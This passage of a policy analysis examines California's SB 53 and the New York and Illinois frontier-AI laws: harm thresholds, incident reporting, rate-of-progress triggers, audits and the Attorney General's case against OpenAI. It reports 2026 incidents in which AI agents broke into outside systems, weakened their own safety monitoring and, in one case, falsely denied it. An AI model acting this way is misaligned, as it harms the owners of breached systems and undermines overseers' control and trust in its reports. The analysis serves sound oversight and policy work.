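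The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to prepare a written statement for rules that could cost $100 million or more in a year, and it adjusts that sum for inflation, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Economic Values Used in Analyses*. California could avoid the inflation problem in the same way, by adjusting its $1 billion threshold in line with a price index, starting from 2025. The legislature would not have to vote on the figure every year.

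The US Department of Transportation also updates its value of a statistical life each year for changes in prices and real incomes. The value rose from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025, an average increase of about 3.5% a year. At these values, $1 billion was equivalent to about 110 deaths in 2012 and 70 in 2025. If the trend continued, it would be equivalent to 50 deaths by about 2035, and California's two thresholds would, by coincidence, match for deaths.

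If California indexed its damage figure to inflation, the threshold would stop falling in real terms, but this would create a new difference between the states unless New York and Illinois adopted the same formula. At 3% inflation, California's figure would be about $1.16 billion after five years, while the other two would still use $1 billion. A developer would then have to treat a possible loss of $1.1 billion as catastrophic in New York and Illinois but not in California.

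## Where casualty and damage thresholds fail as triggers

Adjusting the damage figure for inflation would keep it from losing real value, but most objections to California's thresholds would apply to any number of deaths or dollars, because they concern what such a number can measure and when it can measure it.

### Forecasts by the developer itself

Nobody can count a disaster's victims before it happens, so a duty to deal with catastrophic risk before release depends on a forecast. Under SB 53, the developer makes that forecast. A company that predicts a high risk has to describe the danger in its release report, and its own framework may require expensive safeguards. Predicting a low risk has no downside for the company unless a disaster follows.

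Anthropic's February 2026 risk report rated the risk from automated AI research as low, partly on the basis of a staff survey about using its models. A review by METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and said its own earlier research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before automating it fully. METR did later agree that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low.

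Better methods would help only somewhat. Researchers have described AI catastrophes in increasing detail, but Jackson and colleagues found few methods for assigning probabilities to these scenarios or ranking their importance. Most studies handle expert disagreement by discussing several scenarios in words. A company that wants a low forecast can therefore usually produce one without breaking any accepted rule of the field.

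Any rule meant to prevent a disaster has to rely on a forecast, since the alternative is to wait until people have died. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) makes a dishonest forecast risky. A developer that redacts a published document must generally describe what kind of information it removed and why, and must keep the full version for five years. After a disaster, investigators could compare what the company published with what it knew. The bill does less to correct forecasts that are honest but too optimistic, because it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

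### Harm spread over many incidents

If criminals used a model to steal $1 million from each of 5,000 businesses in separate incidents, the $5 billion loss would not meet California's definition, but a single theft of $1.1 billion could.

Much of the harm that researchers expect from AI-assisted cybercrime consists of small losses. Anterola and colleagues estimated $67.9 billion a year in harm for a publicly available model, of which nearly $50 billion came mainly from phishing, fraud and simple malware. Few such attacks would cause losses close to $1 billion.

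A yearly total would capture these losses but would hardly distinguish one developer from another. On the same estimate, annual losses from any public model of that ability would be about 68 times a $1 billion threshold, so its developer would always be above it.

A better defence of the single-incident rule is that small losses leave time to react. Banks and police usually notice a wave of fraud while it is happening, and a developer can tighten its filters after the first hundred thefts. An attack that kills thousands of people in one day leaves no time for this. The defence is weaker when losses take a long time to appear. If a coding model introduced the same subtle flaw into the software of 5,000 companies, each might discover it years later and blame its own programmers, and nobody would add up the losses.

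### Several contributors to one harm

An attack may involve several people, ordinary software and models from more than one developer. In the Binance theft, for example, it is unclear how much the AI tool added to what the hackers could do without it.

Suppose criminals have a 2% chance of breaking into a hospital's network without AI, 4% with either model A or model B alone, and 12% with both, because the models are good at different parts of the job. Together the models add ten percentage points. Each adds two points compared with a world without AI, which leaves six of the ten unaccounted for. Each adds eight compared with a world where the other model is already available, but that makes a total of 16, more than the actual increase.

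Game theorists divide such joint effects with the Shapley value, which averages a contributor's effect over every order in which the contributors could have joined. Each model's share is then

(2 + 8) ÷ 2 = 5 percentage points

and the two shares add up to ten. But to calculate this, the developer of model A would have to know how well criminals do with model B and with both models together, and it may know neither.

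SB 53 avoids part of this problem because its test is only whether a developer's activity would materially contribute to the harm. Several developers can meet that test for the same attack, and none has to calculate its share of the blame before reporting a risk. The problem returns after an attack, when each developer can see only its own users' activity. The hospital may know more about the attack, and the act also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents. But the Office of Emergency Services can choose whether to review reports from the public, while it must review those from developers.

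### The same duty for 60 deaths and a pandemic

SB 53 requires the same kind of summary for a risk of 60 deaths as for a risk of a pandemic. A 1% chance of 60 deaths is 0.6 expected deaths, and a 0.1% chance of ten million deaths is 10,000, but the act requires no more of the developer in the second case.

The wide range also makes capability thresholds harder to set. Anterola and colleagues aimed their proposed biological threshold at mass-casualty attacks because the companies had written their own thresholds for disasters on that scale. They acknowledge that it would miss much smaller attacks that the statute covers. A developer that used a single threshold would either miss attacks with 60 victims or take the same precautions against them as against a pandemic.

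The act allows for differences in scale by letting a framework contain several tiers of threshold, and the legislature states in its findings that safety depends partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". Treating all catastrophes alike also does limited harm in a disclosure law, since a report on a possible pandemic will presumably contain more alarming facts than one on a smaller catastrophe. It would matter more in a law that used the threshold to block models.

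A legislature could add tiers, for example by requiring a published summary above 50 casualties, an outside review above 10,000 and pre-release notice to the state above one million. Assessors might find the higher tiers easier to apply than the existing threshold, because they may be confident that an attack would not kill a million people even if they cannot tell whether it would kill 40 or 60.

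### Harms that cannot be counted in deaths or dollars

Suppose a political leader replaces thousands of civil servants with AI agents that never refuse an unlawful order. Nobody dies and no property is lost, but the leader has removed an important check on power. Or suppose a government hands more decisions to AI systems each year until its staff can no longer understand or reverse them, though no single day's change would look like an incident.

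California's definition covers models that evade control, but only if someone could foresee harm above the casualty or damage threshold. Anterola and colleagues had a similar problem with automated AI research. They judged it infeasible to model the possible harms because such research has no precedent, though they think it could worsen both the concentration of power and the loss of human control.

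Defenders of numerical thresholds can answer that "concentrated power" is a contested political idea, and that a regulator authorized to police it could punish almost any successful company. They can also point out that constitutional, election and competition law already deal with abuses of power. This is a fairly good answer as long as the people involved remain subject to the courts. It works less well for a gradual loss of control over AI systems, because applying existing law generally requires identifying a person who made a decision. By the time casualties appeared, it might be too late for anyone to correct the systems. SB 53 covers a small part of this danger by requiring frameworks to address models that circumvent oversight during internal use.

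### The 2026 agent incidents

On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages released to parliament. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent retrieved public and non-public data from the Medicare portal.

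The known harm was small. OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept its access. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the company's response (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that he described the breach in a speech to the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the slow disclosure. It also reports that the incident had potentially compromised three other government systems.

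OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of agent runs. On September 10, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness on September 15. The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learned of the breach on September 19, three months after it occurred.

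SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the breach on the facts now public, even if the agent ran on a frontier model. Nobody stole the model's weights, there were no known injuries, the damage was far below $1 billion, and Information Age does not describe the agent deceiving OpenAI. Any report under the act would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the act does not require a developer to warn the owner of a system its model has entered.

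OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed other cases in which agents crossed a boundary without causing a catastrophe.

| Incident | Known result | Did SB 53 require a report? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | Access to non-public files | No, on the public facts |
| OpenAI models leave a test environment and enter Hugging Face's systems | Unauthorised access to production systems | Probably not, without an injury |
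| Claude models enter outside organisations' systems in four incidents | Unauthorised access during cybersecurity tests | Probably not, without an injury |
| OpenAI agents weaken the company's safety monitoring | One agent falsely denies having done so | Possibly, as deception |

The monitoring cases come closest to the statutory definition. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring. SB 53 requires a report when a model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that an agent's false denial came only after it had weakened the monitoring, and that the behaviour may have been what the company called "benign" over-persistence. But a false denial can keep the monitoring weak by delaying repairs.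 The act does not define how much extra risk is material.

By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). SB 53 does not require such a list, so the company can decide which cases to include and when to publish them. Ziosi and colleagues expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious, and want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about them.

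Reports of AI systems entering another organisation's systems would probably not overwhelm officials, because such incidents seem to be much rarer than trivial departures from instructions. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found only four serious incidents, and OpenAI's list had 19 cases of all kinds. Finding the incidents takes far more work than reporting them. Officials might receive too many reports if trivial departures were included. If one run in a million contained one, a billion runs would produce 1,000 reports.

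### The case for a high threshold

A high threshold keeps a law about extreme risks from covering everything that can go wrong with AI. Risk modelling takes experts' time, so a company that had to assess every possible fraud might have less of it for biological weapons. Other laws already cover many lesser harms, including fraud, negligence and breaches of privacy. Developers also know from the threshold which disasters to look for, and they can act before one happens.

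This is a good answer to the objection about accumulated harm, at least where other laws work and losses appear quickly. It also partly answers the objection about forecasts, because a definition of future harm is useful even if nobody can estimate the harm's probability well. To address the objection that all catastrophes trigger the same duty, a legislature could add tiers without lowering the first one. Leaving gradual loss of control to other laws helps only if such laws exist.

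Limiting assessments to risks that could kill many people may be reasonable, but that does not justify applying the same threshold to incident reports, because an event that hurt nobody can still be worth reporting for what it reveals. California could keep its threshold for assessments and drop it for reports. How much work that would add depends on which events developers had to report.

### A threshold based on the rate of progress

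Some triggers don't require an estimate of harm. For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold that a company crosses when a model speeds up AI progress to five times its earlier trend for at least three months.

Three companies' policies include thresholds based on the pace of AI progress. OpenAI's is a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's refers to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Anthropic's requires the rate of progress to double, which the company defines as two years' progress in one. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain, a doubled rate would mean a gain of about 81 times (9 × 9) in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily produce that gain.

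The researchers compare a fivefold rate with a doubled rate by counting the extra progress above trend:

(5 − 1) × 3 months = 12 months

(2 − 1) × 12 months = 12 months

Both therefore put a company one year ahead of where it would otherwise have been. They chose the fivefold version because it requires more advanced AI, so all three companies should be able to accept it as a minimum.

To measure progress, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The annual rate is

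(new model's score − earlier model's score) ÷ years between releases

and the company has crossed the threshold if this is at least five times its baseline rate. The two models must be at least three months apart. The baseline has to come from a fixed period, such as 2024, because a baseline that kept moving would absorb a steady acceleration and the company might never cross the threshold.

Anterola and colleagues tested the rule on Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 was too recent for the comparison, so they used Claude Opus 4.5, which had scored 145 when Anthropic released it 134 days before Mythos Preview. The 16-point increase is equivalent to 43.6 points a year. The baseline, taken from two earlier Claude models, was 16.4 points a year, so progress was 2.66 times as fast. Mythos Preview would have needed a score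 of about 175 to cross the threshold.

The scores were read from a graph, which introduces some error. If each of the four scores were off by one point, the ratio could be as low as 2.1 or as high as 3.4. The conclusion would not change, because even 3.4 is well below five.

The rule has several weaknesses:

- Progress may speed up because a company bought more computing power. The researchers suggest checking for this, but they argue that rapid progress calls for more safeguards whatever its cause.
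- The measurement looks backwards. A new model's score shows how fast the company worked before it had that model to help with research.
- A company can postpone a release to lower its measured rate. If a model gained 30 points in 134 days, waiting another 30 days would reduce the ratio from 5 to about 4.1.
- A steady doubling would never cross a fivefold threshold. After a year, the company would have made the same extra progress as one that crossed it, without triggering anything.

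The last of these is the most serious because it undermines the claim that the two thresholds are equivalent. A rule that measured total extra progress over a year would avoid this problem but might respond more slowly to a sudden jump.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which suggests that a steady doubling is a realistic case. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on model performance, computing power and staffing. The team also used employee surveys and interviewed about 15 employees.

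METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, though the evidence allows other conclusions. Lorica reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and an estimate of 1.4 when METR included models from other laboratories. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's overall range as about 1.3 to 3 times. All these estimates are below the fivefold threshold, but some exceed Anthropic's own threshold of two.

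Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding by saying that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's estimate is narrower because it concerns tasks with clear specifications. Lorica says it is unclear how far the result applies to more complex work.

The answer also depends on which baseline a policy uses. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. AI would then have multiplied the current pace by

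2 ÷ 1.2 = 1.7

so the company would have reached a factor of two compared with its own past, but not compared with a present in which AI gave no help. The April 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, which Anterola and colleagues quote, refers to the rate expected without significant AI contributions. A legislature that adopted such a trigger would need to say exactly which comparison it meant.

Outsiders would also need data on unreleased models. According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at the same rate. Including internal models raised one estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times and made that argument untenable. A rule based on release dates would have missed this evidence.

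Anthropic said it redacted the assessment to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore cannot check whether METR interpreted it correctly.

Anthropic's August risk report shows how much wording can matter when a result is near a threshold. The company wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

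When Anthropic declared on November 10 that it had met its own threshold, it relied partly on what it expected from future models. It did not have to estimate deaths or damage, but it did have to make a forecast, and it made the forecast itself. That forecast led it to declare the threshold met, so self-assessment does not always produce the convenient answer.

A rate-of-progress threshold also measures how fast a model improves, rather than how dangerous it is. A model might improve quickly at mathematics without becoming more useful to a terrorist, and a slowly improving model might still acquire one crucial skill in virology. The trigger is best suited to deciding when to replace old assessments and when a company's safeguards may fall behind its models. If a developer includes such a threshold in its frontier AI framework, SB 53 requires the developer to take the steps the framework promises.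 Lorica points out that regulators still have to decide what counts as AI-driven self-improvement.

### Lower reporting thresholds and near misses

A lower damage threshold would not have brought the Medicare breach within California's reporting rules, because the breach caused no known financial loss. A casualty threshold of one would not have covered it either. To cover such events, a law has to list the kinds of event that developers must report regardless of the harm that results.

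US aviation regulations (49 CFR Part 830) require aircraft operators to notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately of certain serious incidents even if nobody is hurt, including an in-flight fire, a flight control failure and a mid-air collision. They must also report damage to property other than the aircraft above $25,000, compared with the $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53. SB 53 doesn't specify how to value damage or define "serious injury". The aviation regulations do both, and their definition of serious injury includes, for example, one that requires more than 48 hours in hospital.

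Aviation also has a voluntary system for reporting less serious events. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the high ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's crew. The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 and was designed to pass on such lessons.

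Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing them. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, though not for accidents or crimes. People therefore have a reason to report their own mistakes. The number of voluntary reports cannot show how often a problem occurs, because many people who experience it never report it.

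California could adopt the mandatory part by requiring a report whenever a developer learns that its model has entered an outside system without permission. Under the state's current 15-day deadline, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by August 27 at the latest, two weeks before it emailed Services Australia. The 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois would have moved that date up to August 15. Neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI's security team documented the breach, because both start only when the developer discovers an incident. The rule would also have to require the developer to notify the system's owner, who can repair it.

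The voluntary part would be harder to copy. NASA cannot punish the people who report to it, whereas SB 53 lets the Attorney General, who enforces the act, pass incident reports to other government bodies. A developer might therefore hesitate to volunteer an account of its own mistakes. Anonymity would also be harder to preserve, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots but so few large frontier developers that readers could often guess which company a report described.

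## Who checks the assessments

Outsiders may notice when a developer's AI agent breaks into another organisation's systems. A weak risk assessment is much harder for them to spot, because the developer sets its own capability thresholds, runs the tests, judges the results and writes the summary.

A framework might require extra safeguards once a model helps novices complete more than half the steps in a harmless task that stands in for making a pathogen. The company's staff choose the steps, recruit the novices and decide whether a step completed with a hint from a supervisor counts. If they measure 48%, the company can release the model without the safeguards. Readers of the release report could not tell that another team, making equally defensible choices, might have measured 55%.

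SB 53 appoints no one to repeat the test. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that enforcement will therefore depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group adds that a large company could legally state in its framework that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant.

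Employees can also report concerns more easily in some states than in others. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, while Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process and to send monthly updates to the employee who made the report.

### An internal-use summary in California

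Large developers send summaries of internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services on what the law firm O'Melveny calls "a recurring basis". Outsiders cannot read these summaries, though they can read release reports.

Suppose a company uses an unreleased model as a coding agent and has promised in its framework to test every quarter whether such agents can get around its monitoring. In March, its staff find that the agent switched off a log in one of 2,000 test runs. They decide that this is not a material risk and write a summary. The act does not specify how long the summary must be or whether it must mention the log, so a paragraph reporting no material risk might be enough.

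The company submits the summary through a confidential channel, and the public cannot obtain it through a records request. The act sets no standard for judging the summary. Officials do not have to approve it, and the company does not have to hand over the test data. An official who knew the subject might still ask a useful question. The office now employs at least one such person, Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues while at Oxford.

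California considered a more open arrangement. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes a July 2025 draft under which developers would have published their internal-use assessments, with redactions for trade secrets and security. Outside researchers could then have asked about the log, if the company had mentioned it. But publication would have given companies a reason to write less, and some findings, such as a working way to disable the monitoring, would be dangerous to make public.

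### What the Attorney General can punish

Only California's Attorney General can sue over violations, and can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each. The law firm Steptoe lists failing to publish or update the framework as examples. A large developer can also face a penalty for failing to report a critical safety incident, making a false or misleading statement, or failing to follow its own framework.

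The good-faith defence covers only statements, and a statement must be both made in good faith and reasonable. Suppose a company announces that its filters screen all traffic, but it has checked only its public product. Its staff may have believed the claim, but a court could find the claim unreasonable because the company hadn't checked its contractors' accounts. If the company's framework promised to screen all traffic and those accounts were unscreened, the company would also have broken its framework, and good faith would not excuse the breach.

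The penalties are small for companies of this size. Even the smallest developer that the rules for large developers could cover, with $500 million in annual revenue, takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. Illinois and New York allow up to $3 million for later violations. Stelling and colleagues note that it is also unclear what counts as one violation of a framework. A company that skipped the same test on ten models might therefore owe one penalty or ten.

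A company takes on more legal risk by promising more, because a commitment to 500 hours of expert attacks on its filters is much easier to break than a commitment to "appropriate testing". A company can also drop an inconvenient promise by publishing a new framework with a justification within 30 days. Public criticism may discourage this, and customers may prefer a company with firm commitments, but the penalties alone give companies a reason to keep their commitments vague.

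### The first year of enforcement

In February 2026, within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group made the first public allegation of a violation. It said that OpenAI might have violated the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed this and was confident that it complied.

A more detailed allegation followed in September. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes an analysis by the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, which alleges at least three breaches in 2026. OpenAI had said in its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, that it would assess each new model for risks of cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and assign a tier from one to three for each risk. It then released a GPT-5.6 preview, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra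 without publishing a tier for any of them.

OpenAI did publish assessments under its older Preparedness Framework, including a "Critical" cyber rating for GPT-6 Astra. It told Fortune that the older framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the newer one explained how the company's practices met specific legal requirements. The Midas Project replies that the older framework does not assess loss of control. But the version that Stelling and colleagues scored tracked related dangers, such as models copying themselves or undermining safeguards, so OpenAI may have had evidence relevant to loss of control.

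That would not settle the legal question. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it seems to have broken its published framework. If it assigned them internally, the question is whether its release reports adequately summarised the results, as SB 53 requires. Three releases were each missing four tiers, which could count as three violations or 12, for a maximum penalty of $3 million or $12 million. Only the Attorney General can bring a case to decide these questions.

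California said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Senator Scott Wiener, the law's author, said Governor Newsom should have accepted his earlier and broader bill, SB 1047. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state in August to strengthen the law.

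California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company in November. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

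The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI cites the state's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute in its caption, rather than SB 53. Neither law requires 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices in general, so a breach of SB 53 could still support a claim under it. The Attorney General is also asking for an injunction, which could require OpenAI to change how it tests models, whereas SB 53 lets him seek only penalties.

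Bonta alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told the company. He also says OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by mid-October. The two counts may use different definitions, but the gap suggests that an investigator with a subpoena might learn much that voluntary disclosure leaves out.

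Even a subpoena may not get enough information from a company. Bonta says OpenAI responded to one with publicly available material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. These are one side's allegations at the start of a lawsuit, but if they are accurate, the Office of Emergency Services is unlikely to get more from a company through an informal request about a quarterly summary.

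The office's first annual report, due in January 2027, will give the public an official count of critical safety incidents. It may omit the Hugging Face break-in, the best-known incident of 2026, because the state decided that it did not qualify. Illinois's first report is not due until January 2029.

### Illinois's yearly audit

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an outside check. A large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from making companies document their processes to making them demonstrate that the processes work as intended. It compares the audit to those under the European Union's Digital Services Act.

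The enrolled text from the Illinois General Assembly requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor but cannot make the payment depend on the result.

The developer must give auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may require them to read the material on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect model weights and security plans, but an auditor who cannot take a copy away may find it hard to check a complicated calculation or show it to a colleague.

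The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommends improvements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. The lead auditor signs the report, which lists the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest and the methods they used.

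Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, which it also sends to the state. The text is unclear about what else officials may see. One provision gives them access to the report on request "with redactions", while another exempts any unredacted version they hold from public records requests. If the first provision limits officials to a redacted copy, the developer could withhold the same passages from both the state and the public.

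The audit covers the section of the act on frameworks, release reports and internal-use summaries, but the duty to report critical safety incidents is in a separate section. An auditor would check the company's process for identifying incidents, which the framework has to describe, but might not check whether the company had reported each one. Under the engrossed text of the bill, any federal rule that replaced the Illinois requirements would have to require audits of incident reporting as well.

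An auditor's findings could matter outside Illinois. Developers will probably publish one framework for all three states, so a material deviation described in an Illinois audit would also be evidence for California's Attorney General. Illinois, the strictest of the three on audits, may therefore end up checking companies on behalf of the others. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the act as adding to a patchwork of different state rules, while Davis Wright Tremaine sees the three laws as a national standard in practice.

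### Compliance and safety

An auditor checks whether a company followed its framework, so even a finding of full compliance does not show that the company's models are safe. If a framework promises only a short virology quiz, an auditor can truthfully report substantial compliance once the company has given the quiz and published the score, even if the model could guide a novice through work the quiz did not cover. Another company might promise a demanding laboratory study and finish it two weeks late, and its auditor would record a deviation even though that company knows far more about its model than the first does.

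Financial auditing makes the same distinction, since an auditor who approves a company's accounts does not vouch for its business plan. But financial auditors apply detailed accounting rules that the company did not write. Illinois requires AI auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and the rules they check a developer against are largely the developer's own.

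*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a broader form of auditing that includes using deep access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. It sets out four levels of assurance, from an audit of a system over a limited time to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. The highest level would suit a model that might behave well only while an auditor was watching. The paper argues that even the best current outside assessments lack features standard in other industries, such as independent auditors who draw extensively on non-public information.

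The yearly audits that California dropped from SB 53 would also have checked only compliance. The July 2025 committee amendments delayed them until 2030 to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. The amended draft would have required developers to disclose how much access outside testers had before release and what restrictions they worked under.

In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws that could prepare for mandatory third-party audits, though neither requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 sets out how third-party organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the framework a first step towards a system with more required audits, and said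 that safety audits work best against a defined standard.

### What outside reviewers have found

METR has already reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, though no law required it to. It criticised the evidence in the February 2026 report, and in November it found that the August report had understated how much the company's progress had accelerated. Both times, METR disputed the company's reasoning more than its low risk rating.

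A compliance audit might have missed both problems, because Anthropic had published the risk report it promised. A reviewer had to understand the research to see that a staff survey was weak evidence, or that "not yet by a factor of 2" was an uninformative way to describe a figure just below two. But METR's second review came about three months after the report. Anthropic publishes a new report every three to six months, so readers may get an independent opinion only when the assessment is nearly out of date.

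Anthropic and OpenAI both gave evaluators more access in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes employee-like access for six METR staff and likens them to the examiners who work inside large banks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announces agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Reviewer | Basis | Access | Publication |
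|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois auditor, from 2028 | State law | All materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | The developer publishes a redacted report |
| METR at Anthropic | Voluntary agreement | Employee-like, for six people | Anthropic cannot veto reports but can require narrow redactions |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Voluntary agreements | Within an agreed scope | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

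The comparison with bank examiners is only partly right, because examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its practices, while METR can only publish its criticism and hope that the company responds. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. Even narrow redactions can matter a great deal, as they did in METR's assessment of the pace of Anthropic's research.

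These agreements nevertheless give evaluators more time inside a company than an annual auditor may have. A person who works inside a company for months can notice that a test described in a report never took place, or that staff routinely ignore an alarm. An Illinois auditor has a legal right to documents but may see them for only a few weeks a year.

### Scores for company frameworks

Outsiders with no access can still examine what companies promise. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI studied 12 frameworks and scored each company from 0% to 100% on every criterion, producing 780 scores. They gave 10% for a bare mention of a practice and 50% for a structured approach with important gaps. They scored a promise that a company "will" do something higher than a statement that it "may consider" it. One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the four areas, another did it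 for governance, and two more reviewed all the scores.

Each area counts for a quarter of the total. Anthropic's score, for example, is

(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4 ≈ 34%

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | G42 | Meta | Google DeepMind | Median of all 12 | Best score on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 17% | 23% | 22% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 21% | 28% | 18% | 27% | 21% | 17% | 39% |
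| Treating risks | 41% | 38% | 24% | 20% | 27% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 38% | 15% | 12% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 24% | 21% | 20% | 18% | 54% |

Microsoft and Amazon scored 18%, xAI and NVIDIA 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The gap between the median and the best existing practice is widest in governance, where companies could borrow established methods from other industries. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The best existing practice scores lowest in analysing and evaluating risks, which suggests that no company has yet worked out how to do it well.

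The scores measure promises, so a company could earn marks by committing to outside audits and then choose an incompetent auditor. It could also break a promise, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without publishing the test results it had promised. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell a careful company that writes little from a careless one that writes a lot. Their scores for Anthropic predate the policy it adopted in February 2026.

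Rankings depend on what evidence the assessor considers. Another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% but Meta only 5%, because it looked beyond the frameworks. Assessors in a small field can also easily end up judging work they contributed to. SaferAI, for example, had helped G42 write the framework that came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check for favouritism.

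### Independence, expertise and cost

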